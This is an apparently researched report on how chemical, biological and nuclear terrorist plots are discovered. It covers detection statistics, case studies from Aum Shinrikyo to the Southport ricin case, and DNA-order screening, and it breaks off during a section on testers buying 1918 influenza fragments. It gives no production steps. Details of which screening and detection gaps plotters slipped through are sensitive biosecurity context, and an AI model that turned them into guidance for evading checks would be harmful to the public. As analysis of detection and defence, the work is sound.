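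Informants have stopped some chemical plots too. The National Academies describe a 1997 plan to blow up a natural gas plant near Dallas. The plotters believed the explosion would release large quantities of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. The FBI identified the four plotters through an informant in their group.

### How this compares with terrorist plots in general

The best comparison is *The Plots that Failed* (2011), by Erik Dahl of the Naval Postgraduate School in California. It covers 176 plots and attacks against American targets outside Iraq and Afghanistan that failed between 1987 and October 2010, involving any type of weapon. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped 128 of them. Another 15 failed during the attempt, and the plotters called off nine. For the remaining 24, public sources gave either no reason or contradictory ones.

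Dahl then looked at what helped stop those 128 plots, 89 in the United States and 39 overseas. One plot can appear in several rows.

| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (of 89) | Overseas plots (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted phone calls, emails or online activity | 11 | 6 |
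| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters themselves | 5 | 0 |

In Dahl's cases, agencies usually stopped plots because somebody told them precisely what a particular group was planning. That person was more often an informant or a member of the public than a spy abroad. Analysts seldom pieced a plot together from scattered fragments. Dahl uses his figures to dispute a common belief about intelligence failures, that agencies already hold the clues and fail to "connect the dots".

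The authorities often recruit informants only after a member of the public has reported a plot. In 2006 a shop employee in New Jersey who was copying a customer's video saw that it showed men firing what he took to be automatic weapons. He told the police, the FBI placed two informants among the men, and agents watched them for 15 months before arresting them for plotting to attack an army base. Dahl's category of human intelligence covers both the employee and the informants, so his table can't show how many plots the authorities would have missed without a tip from the public. That number would be more useful for deciding whether to recruit informants or make it easier for people to report suspicions.

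For terrorism against American targets, then, human intelligence helped in 80 of the 128 thwarted plots and chance encounters in nine. Binder's description of CBRN plots has these almost the other way round. Some of the contrast probably comes from the way the researchers count:

- Dahl puts tips from the public together with informants and undercover agents, while the summary of Binder's talk mentions only informants, undercover agents and stings. A CBRN plot that a neighbour reported could be missing from Binder's small group and would certainly be in Dahl's large one.
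- Dahl covers American targets up to 2010, and 121 of his 176 plots came after the attacks of September 2001, when the FBI was hunting hard for terrorists. Binder covers the whole world from 1990 to 2024, including countries where police had no such programme.
- Dahl credits every factor that helped to stop a plot, so a case can count for an informant and an intercepted email at once. If START's coders choose a single mode of discovery, the results will differ even for identical cases.

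There may also be a real difference, since an informant has no group to join when a plotter works alone. But most events in START's database involve formal groups, so lone plotters cannot be the whole explanation unless they were much more common among the plots that police stopped than among the rest. Neither Binder's figures nor Dahl's show whether they were.

Dahl lists five cases in which plotters announced themselves, and four of them involved right-wing or other non-Islamist extremists. In one, a Florida man wrote to judges in Colorado threatening biological warfare, and police searched his home and found what he needed to make ricin. People who announce their plots are easy to find and were perhaps never very likely to kill anybody.

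Current evidence suggests that tips and informants work well against groups, and that discovering and stopping CBRN plots probably depends more on luck than it does for terrorist plots in general. Nobody has published figures good enough to show how much more.

### What the counts leave out

Intelligence services keep many successes secret. Paul Pillar, a former CIA official whom Dahl quotes, thinks the public knows about only a small part of them, because describing an operation may prevent it from working again. This secrecy probably affects surveillance most, so detection could be better than it appears.

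The secrecy also varies by country. The Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others in the 35 years that the database covers. In the United States, 76 of the 125 recorded events ended before an attack, compared with only 10 of 52 in Iraq. American police are no doubt better placed to stop a plot than police in a war zone, but an American arrest also produces a public court case, while a failed plot in Iraq may leave no record that researchers could find.

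A rise in the number of foiled plots does not necessarily mean that there were more plots. As far as Binder can tell, START's count of plots that ended before an attack rises and falls with enforcement. The count rose between 2015 and 2020, when researchers recorded 36 such plots. Both this rise and the later decline came one to two years after the rise and decline in the Islamic State's own chemical attacks. There may have been more plots in those years, but police may also have been looking harder and so found a larger share of them.

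Some reported successes are less significant than they sound. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins has pointed out that terrorists talk about far more operations than they could ever carry out. After an arrest, this talk is counted as a foiled plot. In 2002 the FBI arrested men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. Officials presented the arrests as a major success, but investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack. Researchers at Syracuse University examined cases against people the government had identified as international terrorists in the five years after September 2001, and found that only about one in five led to a conviction.

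Stings also make it hard to judge how dangerous a CBRN plot was. A man who agrees to buy nerve agent from an undercover officer has shown that he wants it, but not that he could have made it or found a real seller. If getting the agent was the main obstacle, the sting removed someone who would probably have stayed harmless, though police would be taking a terrible risk by letting him keep looking.

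Dahl acknowledges a more basic problem, which is that his study includes only plots that failed. Informants helped to stop at most 66 domestic plots (some of those 66 cases rested on tips or undercover agents), but informants may also have been close to attackers who succeeded. To learn whether informants make plots more likely to fail, a researcher would have to compare failed plots with successful ones.

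### The missing denominator

Nobody can calculate the detection rate, meaning the share of plots that the authorities stopped, because nobody knows how many plots existed. Some people plan an attack, fail to grow a biological agent or lose their nerve, and tell no one. Others may explore a chemical weapon and then use a bomb, so investigators learn only about the bomb.

START's American figures show how much this matters. Of the 125 recorded events, 49 were attacks or attempts and 76 ended earlier. If the authorities stopped all 76, the detection rate would be 76 divided by 125, or 61%. That assumption is generous, because the plotters must have abandoned some of them. The other rows in the table change one assumption at a time, and the numbers they add or remove are invented.

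| Assumption | Plots stopped | All plots | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database is complete | 76 | 125 | 61% |
| Another 75 plots fizzled out and nobody noticed | 76 | 200 | 38% |
| Another 25 plots were stopped in secret | 101 | 150 | 67% |
| 30 of the stopped plots would have gone nowhere | 46 | 95 | 48% |

Every row is consistent with the public record. If 175 plots had been abandoned unnoticed, the rate would fall to 25%. Any claim that the police catch most CBRN plotters, or few of them, therefore depends on a guess about how many went unnoticed.

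The plots that the police missed matter even if they fizzled out harmlessly, because some may have failed for lack of skill, which AI could partly supply. If good advice had turned one in ten of the 75 undetected plots into attacks, there would have been seven or eight more attacks than the 49 on record, all by people the police had failed to notice. This increase could not have been predicted from the past record of detection, because the police would have found the same number of plots.

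A police or intelligence agency could roughly estimate the missing number from its own files by checking how many of the plotters discovered by chance were already known to its investigators. If 20 plots had surfaced through chance events such as traffic stops, and five of the plotters were already under investigation, that would suggest that investigators knew about roughly a quarter of all plots. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some and seeing how many of the next catch carry a tag.

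Plotters whom police happen to stop on the road probably differ from other plotters, though the method assumes they don't. A careless plotter is more likely to be stopped and also more likely to have attracted an informant's attention, so the estimate would overstate the share of plots that investigators detect. It would still be better than having no estimate of the total number of plots, but only the agencies have the files needed to make it. Binder ended his talk by asking law enforcement officials to make themselves available to researchers who study how plots are discovered.

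## What do particular plots show about why detection worked or failed?

Individual cases can't give a detection rate either, but they do show how the authorities found some plotters and missed others. The questions for each case are what the first signal was, who noticed it, how close the plot was to a working weapon, and whether the plotters lacked some scarce knowledge. Detection failed in four of the eight cases here and succeeded in the other four, but that split is a poor guide to how often detection works, because the cases are famous for being alarming or embarrassing. Four of the cases involve ricin, and none involves an agent that could have caused a pandemic.

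### An attack that looked like bad hygiene

In September and October 1984, 751 people fell ill with salmonella after eating at restaurants in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune nearby, had contaminated the salad bars. They wanted to keep other voters at home so that their own candidates could win a county election. Nobody died, but 45 people went to hospital.

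The first signal was the illness itself, which doctors noticed within days. Health officials considered deliberate contamination, but nobody had claimed responsibility and they could see no motive, so they blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Some residents suspected the commune from the start, and an Oregon congressman accused it publicly in early 1985. Police got a key lead only that September, when Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and accused them of the poisonings. Investigators then found the same strain of salmonella in the commune's medical laboratory.

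An insider solved the case, but a year too late to prevent anything. The group already had the knowledge it needed, because it had its own laboratory and medical staff and chose a common bacterium. The delay did little harm because the attackers stopped after the salad bars and salmonella rarely kills. With a lethal contagious agent, even a few weeks of mistaking an attack for a natural outbreak could be disastrous.

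### Many signals and a late raid

The Japanese police had much more warning about Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. In 1989 a lawyer campaigning against the cult disappeared with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge turned up in their flat. In June 1994 somebody released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time. Police there focused on a local man who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was among the victims. In July, neighbours of an Aum compound complained of foul smells. That autumn, police found traces of sarin production in soil near the compound, and a national newspaper reported the finding on New Year's Day 1995.

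The police finally planned raids on Aum's premises for 22 March. The cult learned that raids were coming and attacked on 20 March, partly to disrupt the investigation.

The first signs of Aum's activities came from victims' families, neighbours and chemical evidence. By early 1995 the police had identified a suspect group, a weapon and a place. They moved slowly because several regional forces each held part of the case, they were wary of appearing to persecute a registered religion, and Japan had no law against making sarin. More informants would not have removed any of those obstacles. Aum is evidence that a large organisation making a chemical weapon leaves signs others can detect, but that detection doesn't prevent an attack unless the police act on it in time.

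Aum had a weapon that worked, but poorly. Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst, notes in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, that despite its scientists and money, the cult killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed subway. The sarin was impure and the cult released it crudely. This lack of skill did not prevent the attack, but it probably saved many lives.

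### An insider with all the knowledge he needed

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001 and made 17 others ill. The first signal was again a patient, a newspaper photo editor in Florida whose doctors diagnosed anthrax in early October. By then the attacker had posted the first letters.

The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the case. The FBI's scientific evidence linked the anthrax in the letters to a flask in his care, but in 2011 a National Research Council committee judged that the science alone could not establish where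 the anthrax came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues still doubt that he did it.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, he had training, material and a laboratory, and an AI model would have added little to what he knew. The police had no outside purchase to notice and no accomplice to recruit. But a panel of psychiatrists and other experts who read his medical records concluded in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, had the army known about it. Vetting the few people who work with dangerous pathogens is an actor-focused measure, and it covers a much smaller group than the general public. Expertise gave the attacker access to an extraordinary weapon, but he did not kill an extraordinary number of people with it. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people with guns at an Orlando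 nightclub in 2016.

### The boy who had been referred three times

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls with a knife at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and injured many other people. Police later found ricin under his bed. The first report of the Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, reconstructs what various people had known about the teenager over nearly five years. Of the people discussed here, the teenager most resembles Martin, the invented attacker who works alone.

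| Date | What he did | Who knew before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Repeatedly took a knife to school, intending to use it | Police, who did not effectively tell the county council until he had attacked someone |
| November 2019 | Read about a school shooting on a school computer | His new school, which did not pass the browsing record to Prevent |
| December 2019 | Took weapons to his old school to kill a boy, then attacked another pupil | School, police, social services and Prevent |
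| 2021 | Twice downloaded a document that included advice on poisons | No public agency |
| January and February 2022 | Bought castor beans and laboratory equipment online | The retailers. His father and a neighbour saw some of the parcels |
| March 2022 | Carried a knife on a bus and told police he wanted to stab someone | Police and social services |
| July 2024 | Kept weapons and containers of unexplained fluid at home | His parents |

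Prevent is the British programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism. Lord Anderson's review *Lessons for Prevent* records that the boy's school referred him to it three times between 2019 and 2021. Each time, Prevent officers declined to send his case to a Channel panel, where several agencies agree on how to deal with someone. The inquiry found that they should have sent it all three times, given what counter-terrorism police ought to have known. Prevent officers were looking for terrorists, and the boy had no ideological cause. An earlier official review, summarised in The MJ's *Southport attack report highlights issues Prevent*, found that his obsession with extreme violence should have counted despite an "absence of ideology".

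The best chance to find the ricin ingredients came on 17 March 2022, when the boy went missing from home and police found him on a bus with a knife. He said he had wanted to stab someone and admitted he had at least thought about using poison. Officers attributed the episode to his mental health. Fulford concluded that if the agencies had had even a roughly adequate understanding of his history, they would have arrested him and very probably searched his home, where they would have found the castor seeds and the terrorist material on his computer. Lancashire Constabulary accepted that it had had an opportunity to arrest him, according to Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*.

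This was harder than it looks in hindsight. Castor beans are legal to own, and he ordered more equipment six weeks after the bus incident, so a search in March might have found only the beans and a few odd purchases. The document would have helped officers to understand them. Even so, he was a violent boy with a knife who mentioned poison to the police, and finding him required no surveillance or luck. The inquiry's main criticism is that every agency passed him to another and none took responsibility for the danger he posed. Paying for more detectives would not have fixed that unless someone was also responsible for putting the information together.

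His parents could have stopped him too. By late July 2024 they knew that he was secretly collecting weapons and still wanted to carry out an attack. A week before the killings, his father prevented him from taking a taxi to his old school. That day the father also poured a container of blue fluid down the toilet without knowing what it was. The inquiry accepted that the parents did not understand the significance of the ricin, but concluded that the attack would not have happened if they had reported what they did know. Unlike the colleague who dismissed Martin's remarks, thinking he was drunk, the parents took their son seriously, but they kept quiet because they feared that the authorities would take him into care or custody.

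The boy had made a crude but toxic ricin preparation. Martin Pearce, a government scientist who gave expert evidence for the prosecution, concluded that the beans the boy had bought could have yielded significant quantities of ricin and, in certain circumstances, killed many people. Pearce's estimate covers what the raw material might have produced, not what the boy could have delivered to victims. The boy had had the beans for two and a half years when he attacked with a knife. Nobody has established whether he couldn't find a way to use the poison or preferred the knife.

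The judge who sentenced him was sure that he had followed the instructions in the document he downloaded in 2021. He was a teenager, and he produced the toxin before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot's refusals would not have kept him from learning how to make it. A model could still have helped with whatever he didn't know about using the toxin, and with other agents for which written instructions are not enough.

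The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) describes new guidance that makes clearer when staff should refer people who are dangerous but have no clear ideology. This should help, though a lack of referrals was not the problem in Southport. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* points to a different gap, a shortage of "online tripwires" that would alert the authorities to a worrying pattern of purchases. No law required the retailers to report an order for castor beans. A very similar order in Germany had led to an arrest six years before the Southport attack.

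### Cologne: a purchase and a phone call

Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in Cologne, bought at least 1,000 castor beans through Amazon's marketplace in May 2018. Police arrested him on 12 June. The fullest account of the case is an article in CTC Sentinel that Florian Flade, a German security journalist, wrote before the trial.

The German authorities had already dealt with him several times. In December 2017 he told Cologne officials that he had lost his passport, which made the police wonder whether he was hiding travel to a war zone. He had tried twice that autumn to reach Syria but got no further than Turkey. In January 2018 his wife accused him of domestic violence, and police ordered him out of the flat for at least ten days. She withdrew the complaint later that month. None of this pointed to ricin, because he had not yet placed the orders that led to his detection. In Southport,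 the police encounter came two months after the purchases, so there was already something for a search to find.

A member of the public then told the domestic intelligence service that H. was probably a radicalised supporter of the Islamic State, and a foreign intelligence service warned about his purchases. Flade, citing a German security official, says the warning came from a British agency that had spotted the purchases through electronic surveillance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of More Sophisticated IS-Inspired Attacks* attributes it to an American service, which German media presumed to be the CIA.

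The phone tip from the public probably contributed more to preventing the attack than Flade suggests. Flade concludes that police succeeded only because intelligence services flagged the purchases, but DW reported German officials as saying that the foreign warning was not conclusive enough to act on and that the tip helped confirm their suspicions. A gardener might buy a thousand castor beans, and an Islamic State sympathiser may never do anything violent, but the combination justified a wiretap and round-the-clock surveillance.

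Police found 84.3 milligrams of ricin and 3,150 castor beans in the flats H. used, along with bomb components and 250 small metal balls. They could trace only 2,100 of the beans to internet orders, and the origin of the rest was still unknown when Flade wrote. Even successful monitoring of online purchases had therefore missed a large part of the supply.

An official told Flade that the ricin was potentially lethal, and prosecutors alleged that the couple had tested some on a hamster. The hamster survived, which investigators attributed to the way the couple did the test. But H. did not have a finished weapon, and German officials thought it would be very difficult to combine ricin with a bomb. The federal police chief, Holger Münch, said investigators did not know what H. meant to attack (Manila Bulletin, *Germany foiled biological attack with Tunisian arrest*, 2018). A German court sentenced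 H. to ten years in prison in 2020, and his wife later received eight.

H. relied on others for knowledge he lacked. Prosecutors said that one contact on the messaging app Telegram advised him on making ricin and another sent him information on explosives. He was probably also following a jihadist group's online video, which two brothers arrested by French police in Paris a month earlier allegedly had too. Instructions and a patient human adviser were enough for him to make a toxin, but not a weapon.

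### London: a plot without the poison

In January 2003 British police raided a flat in Wood Green, north London, and announced that they had found traces of ricin. The lead came from Algerian security officials, who had detained Mohamed Meguerba after he skipped bail in Britain and who passed on what he told them about a poison plot. The conditions of his interrogation raised suspicions of torture, so the details of his account may be unreliable.

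The central dispute was whether the plotters had any ricin, and scientific testing indicated that police found none. A rough first test at the flat suggested ricin, but within days scientists at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, ran more careful tests and could not confirm it. The public did not learn this for more than two years. In the meantime, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, mentioned a British poison cell when he argued at the United Nations for confronting Iraq.

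Police did find 22 castor beans, equipment and a recipe, according to Flade, compared with 3,150 beans in Cologne. A jury convicted Kamel Bourgass of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives, for which he received 17 years, but could not agree on the more serious charge of conspiracy to murder. The other suspects were acquitted or prosecutors abandoned their trials. Bourgass was certainly dangerous, since he stabbed a detective, Stephen Oake, to death while being arrested in Manchester.

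Detection therefore worked early, perhaps too early to tell what it prevented. Bourgass had a recipe but had apparently not made a poison from it. He may have lacked the skill, or he may have needed more time. Early arrests protect the public, but they provide only weak evidence about how a plot would have ended.

### Sydney: the tip came after the first attempt

In Sydney in 2017, two brothers, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, planned a device to release poison gas. CTC Sentinel's *From the Editor*, written while the case was still before the courts, says the alleged target was crowded places and the cell was in touch with a senior Islamic State controller. Courts later convicted both men of preparing terrorist acts.

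The gas device was the plotters' second plan. On 15 July 2017 they had taken a bomb hidden in luggage to Sydney airport for an Etihad flight, but turned back at check-in, apparently because the bag was too heavy. Australian police first heard of the plot on 26 July, from a foreign intelligence service, and made arrests three days later. Israel later claimed credit for the tip.

Foreign intelligence stopped the chemical plot at an early stage. Police said at the time that the plotters were a long way from a functioning gas device. But the intelligence arrived 11 days too late to stop the bomb, which had failed because of a baggage problem. A list of foiled CBRN plots would count the case as a success even though detection missed the bomb.

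The controller overseas had coached the brothers and arranged for bomb components to reach them by air freight. Their need to communicate with him gave intelligence services a chance to notice them. Miotto worries that a chatbot lets plotters do without such middlemen. That worry applies to the coaching here, but the brothers would still have needed the controller for the components.

### Gujarat: a traffic stop that wasn't quite luck

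On 8 November 2025 the anti-terrorism squad in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped a car and arrested Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a doctor from Hyderabad who had trained in China. Hindustan Times' *Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed* reports that officers recovered three pistols, about 30 cartridges and nearly four litres of castor oil. His phone records led them to two alleged accomplices.

Police stopped him on the road because of a confidential tip-off, according to ThePrint. It is unclear what the informant told them. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip* (2025) reports that the officers found weapons first and suspected poison only when they saw a large quantity of castor seeds in the car. If that is right, the guns led police to the ricin plot. They would have had much less to find if he had bought only seeds and stayed at home.

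Accounts of the seizure disagree about whether the material was castor oil or castor-bean mash. The Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict's *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India* (2025) describes nearly four kilograms of mash. The difference matters because people use ordinary castor oil as a laxative and a lubricant, while the mash is what remains of the toxic bean. Sources also disagree about whether the men's Islamic State handler was in Afghanistan or Pakistan.

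Police said that Saiyed was two stages away from producing ricin and was waiting for the handler to tell him when and where to use it. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reported that India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026 and alleged that Saiyed had turned his home into a secret laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case* reported that forensic work was still under way at that point. No court has ruled on the claims, so "two stages away" remains the investigators' own estimate. Saiyed had a medical degree and kilograms of materials but had apparently not yet produced any toxin, and nobody outside the investigation knows whether he was stuck or just in no hurry.

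Bergen writes that ricin weapons in terrorists' hands have almost invariably been duds, and notes that none of the militants in London, Cologne or Gujarat used one. But the authorities arrested all of them first, so these cases are weak evidence that ricin is hard to use. Southport is better evidence, because that attacker had the poison and was free to use it.

### Informants, a worried citizen and an extortion case

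Several American chemical plots that the National Academies reviewed were uncovered through the same few kinds of lead. In Tennessee in 2004, a citizen phoned the state's investigation bureau about Demetrius Van Crocker's extremist rants, and the bureau told the FBI. Van Crocker wanted sarin and tried to get it from an undercover agent. He also claimed to have made mustard agent, but there is no evidence that he did.

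In 2008 Jeffrey Detrixhe offered to sell 62 pounds of sodium cyanide to an FBI informant for $10,000. It is not clear that he wanted to poison anybody himself, and he admitted to second thoughts about the sale because the buyer would probably use the cyanide for something bad. Investigators looking only for people who intend an attack might have ignored him. He came to their attention because he had to find a buyer. The public record does not show how he obtained so much cyanide.

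Myron Tereshchuk was under investigation for online extortion when officers searched his Maryland home in 2004. They found materials for grenades, literature on poisons and items for making ricin. There is no public sign that anyone had suspected him of terrorism. The National Academies call such luck "problematic as a strategy". It is unclear how much danger the search averted, since prosecutors did not charge him with possessing ricin.

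Officials can also overstate what they have found. In 2014 the FBI arrested Ryan Chamberlain in California after he tried to buy toxins from an online black market. Prosecutors claimed that his flat contained 1,000 to 2,000 lethal doses of abrin, a plant toxin similar to ricin, but the judge later said that prosecutors had never had a reliable basis for that figure. This case, the missing ricin in London and the disputed mash in Gujarat are reasons to distrust early official statements about how close a plot came to success.

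### Why nuclear material is different

Three well-known stings caught sellers with only small samples of uranium. In 2006, Georgian police arrested a Russian trader who had brought up to 100 grams of highly enriched uranium to a meeting with an undercover buyer. In 2010, two Armenians carried 18 grams into Georgia by train, hidden in a lead-lined cigarette packet, and sold it to an undercover officer. Moldovan police seized about four grams in a similar sting in 2011. The sellers generally claimed that they could get much more, but investigators never found a larger supply.

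Those three seizures add up to little more than 120 grams. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 as approximately the amount from which someone might make a bomb. The smugglers therefore had about half of one per cent of what a buyer would need, even if their uranium had been pure uranium-235. They knew nothing about weapon design and did not need to, and such knowledge would not have made a bomb possible with so little uranium.

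This kind of trade seems rare, at least among the cases that governments report to the IAEA. Member states reported 4,626 incidents of nuclear or other radioactive material outside proper control between 1993 and the end of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency classes 359, or about 8%, as confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. The intent behind another 1,120 is unknown, and the remaining 3,147 probably had no connection to trafficking or malicious use. Many of those 3,147 involved careless disposal or stray industrial sources. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the agency attributes the increase to late reports of older events. Only three of the 2024 incidents were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025).

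Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994. Where investigators could establish a motive, it was mainly money. But reporting is voluntary, and the IAEA does not know how many sales succeeded. Some sellers caught in stings might never have taken the risk if an undercover officer had not offered to buy.

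Control of material matters more here than knowledge of intent. Terrorists cannot enrich uranium themselves, so they have to get it from a government's stock. There are few such stocks, and governments can guard, weigh and count them. A missing kilogram is a warning sign even if nobody knows who took it or why. A search for people with murderous intent can miss the thief, who may only want money, and the uranium may already have been stolen by the time a buyer who wants to kill people appears. Guards and inventories also work against buyers whom no intelligence service has heard of.

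None of this applies to ricin. Anyone can grow castor plants, gardeners buy the beans for decoration, and no inventory could show that a thousand of them had gone to the wrong person, so the Cologne police needed evidence of H.'s sympathies before they could infer much from the purchase. Control is also less consistent for other radioactive material, which many hospitals and industrial sites use and which could go into a radiological weapon. Of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts reported since 1993, about 400 happened during transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59% of those cases, or roughly 240.

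### Contacts gave plotters away more often than preparation did

The plotters in London, Sydney, Cologne and Gujarat all had contacts in a wider network, and in at least three of the four cases someone outside their immediate circle passed on a warning before the plotters were ready. The Southport attacker had no network, and Ivins, if he was guilty, worked alone. People around them saw disturbing behaviour, but nobody connected it to a weapon in time. As with Boko Haram, the case for informants and foreign intelligence is stronger against groups than against lone attackers. Cologne is a partial exception because a purchase helped to identify H., but he was also a suspected Islamic State sympathiser already known to the authorities.

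Lack of skill had a less consistent effect. It did not stop the Rajneeshees or Ivins, but it reduced the harm Aum did and may have delayed the plotters in London and Gujarat. The ricin makers in Southport and Cologne produced some toxin from instructions already online, so an AI model's refusal to help does little to stop someone making an easily made poison. The case for restricting models is stronger for agents such as anthrax and sarin, where even Aum's scientists fell short.

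| Case | First useful signal and who noticed it | Main source of the lead | Nearness to a working weapon | Did missing knowledge hold the plotters back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 | Illness, noticed by doctors but taken for an accident | Insider's accusation, a year later | Used, 751 ill | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | A disappearance, smells and sarin traces, noticed by neighbours and police | Police inquiries, acted on too late | Used, 13 dead in Tokyo | Partly: the sarin was poor and the anthrax failed |
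| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Illness, noticed by doctors | None before the attack | Used, 5 dead | No, if the FBI identified the right man |
| Southport, 2024 | Violence and threats, noticed by school and police | None that led to the ricin before the knife attack | Crude ricin made, never used | Not for making the toxin. Unknown for using it |
| London, 2003 | A detainee's statements, passed on by Algeria | Foreign service | Recipe and 22 beans, no confirmed ricin | Possibly |
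| Sydney, 2017 | Foreign intelligence about the plotters | Foreign service | Gas device far from complete | Partly, despite a coach overseas |
| Cologne, 2018 | Bean purchases, noticed by a foreign service | Purchase, foreign service and a public tip | 84.3 milligrams of ricin, no finished device | Not for making the toxin. Probably for the device |
| Gujarat, 2025 | Confidential tip-off to police, content unknown | Informant or other confidential source | Two stages from ricin, by the police account | Unclear |
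| Georgia and Moldova, 2006–2011 | Offers to sell uranium, noticed by police | Stings | Grams, against the kilograms a bomb needs | No, the obstacle was material |

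## How far can screening buyers and controlling materials stop an unknown attacker?

Police in Cologne could learn little from the purchase of a thousand castor beans until they knew who had bought them. An order for part of the smallpox genome is more revealing, and gives a company good reason to ask questions even if it has never heard of the customer. This check doesn't depend on an informant, a leaked remark or a police record, because it applies to something that every attacker using that route has to obtain. However, nearly everyone it delays is innocent.

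Screening buyers and controlling materials work best when attackers cannot do without the material, few suppliers sell it, and ordinary customers seldom want it. Highly enriched uranium meets all three conditions, castor beans meet at most the first, and synthetic DNA is somewhere in between.

### Why DNA orders are worth checking

A virus is a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and the code is often short enough for scientists to rebuild the virus from DNA made to order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and its partners, compares DNA orders with more than 200 other points where a defender might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and none looked as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA, whereas an attacker who cannot get one kind of laboratory animal can choose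 a pathogen that doesn't require it. A DNA order also reveals what the customer wants to make, which an order for pipettes does not. Gene-length DNA is hard to make at home, so most of it comes from roughly 200 companies, about 70% of them in China, the United States and the European Union.

IFP campaigns for mandatory screening, and its claim is about engineered pathogens. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that DNA can be altered in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*. She thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many.

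### From the order to the decision

Suppose Martin, the invented lone attacker, orders a piece of a dangerous virus from a company that screens. He supplies a name, a delivery address and the sequence he wants. Under British government guidance published in October 2024, he should also declare any "sequence of concern" (a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) and explain why he needs it. He is unlikely to do so, but a declaration saves time for honest customers.

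Software then compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Dangerous and harmless organisms share a lot of DNA, so a program that flagged every resemblance would delay a lot of ordinary research. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the British definition of what to flag is narrower. The sequence must contribute to disease or toxicity, its best match must be a regulated agent, and it must not also occur in an unregulated organism or toxin.

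The company also checks the customer. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, describe five practices on which national and international guidance converged in 2024 and 2025:

- Companies apply stricter checks to orders that contain sequences of concern.
- They verify the identity of every customer.
- They verify that anyone ordering a sequence of concern is a legitimate user of such material.
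- They verify that the particular use is legitimate.
- They look along the supply chain, in case the buyer is a reseller or is ordering for somebody else.

A scientist who orders the gene for a fluorescent protein therefore only has to show who she is, while Martin has to name an institution and a project that he doesn't have.

If the software flags an order, an employee reviews it. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the reviewer looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before the company decides whether to make the sequence. Free software can check sequences, but a person has to read publication records and confirm affiliations, which makes this review the expensive part of screening. IFP cites a study in which a human check cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost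 $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of labour in which companies are expected to detect suspicious orders and governments have to find out whether a bad actor is behind them. If the company only refuses the order, Martin can still go elsewhere, as he could after a chatbot account ban, but a report gives investigators his name.

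In 1995 a supplier of live bacteria noticed a suspicious buyer whom nobody was investigating, but only after shipping his order. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with ties to white supremacists, had used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria from a culture collection in Maryland. When he telephoned to ask why they were taking so long, an employee thought he didn't sound like a professional microbiologist. Her company alerted the authorities, who recovered the vials unopened. Harris was convicted only of fraud, and it is unclear what he meant to do. In 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens.

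### What happened when testers placed orders

The best-known test of DNA suppliers used the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to buy fragments of the virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order. The researchers, who described the work publicly in 2024, did not build the virus.

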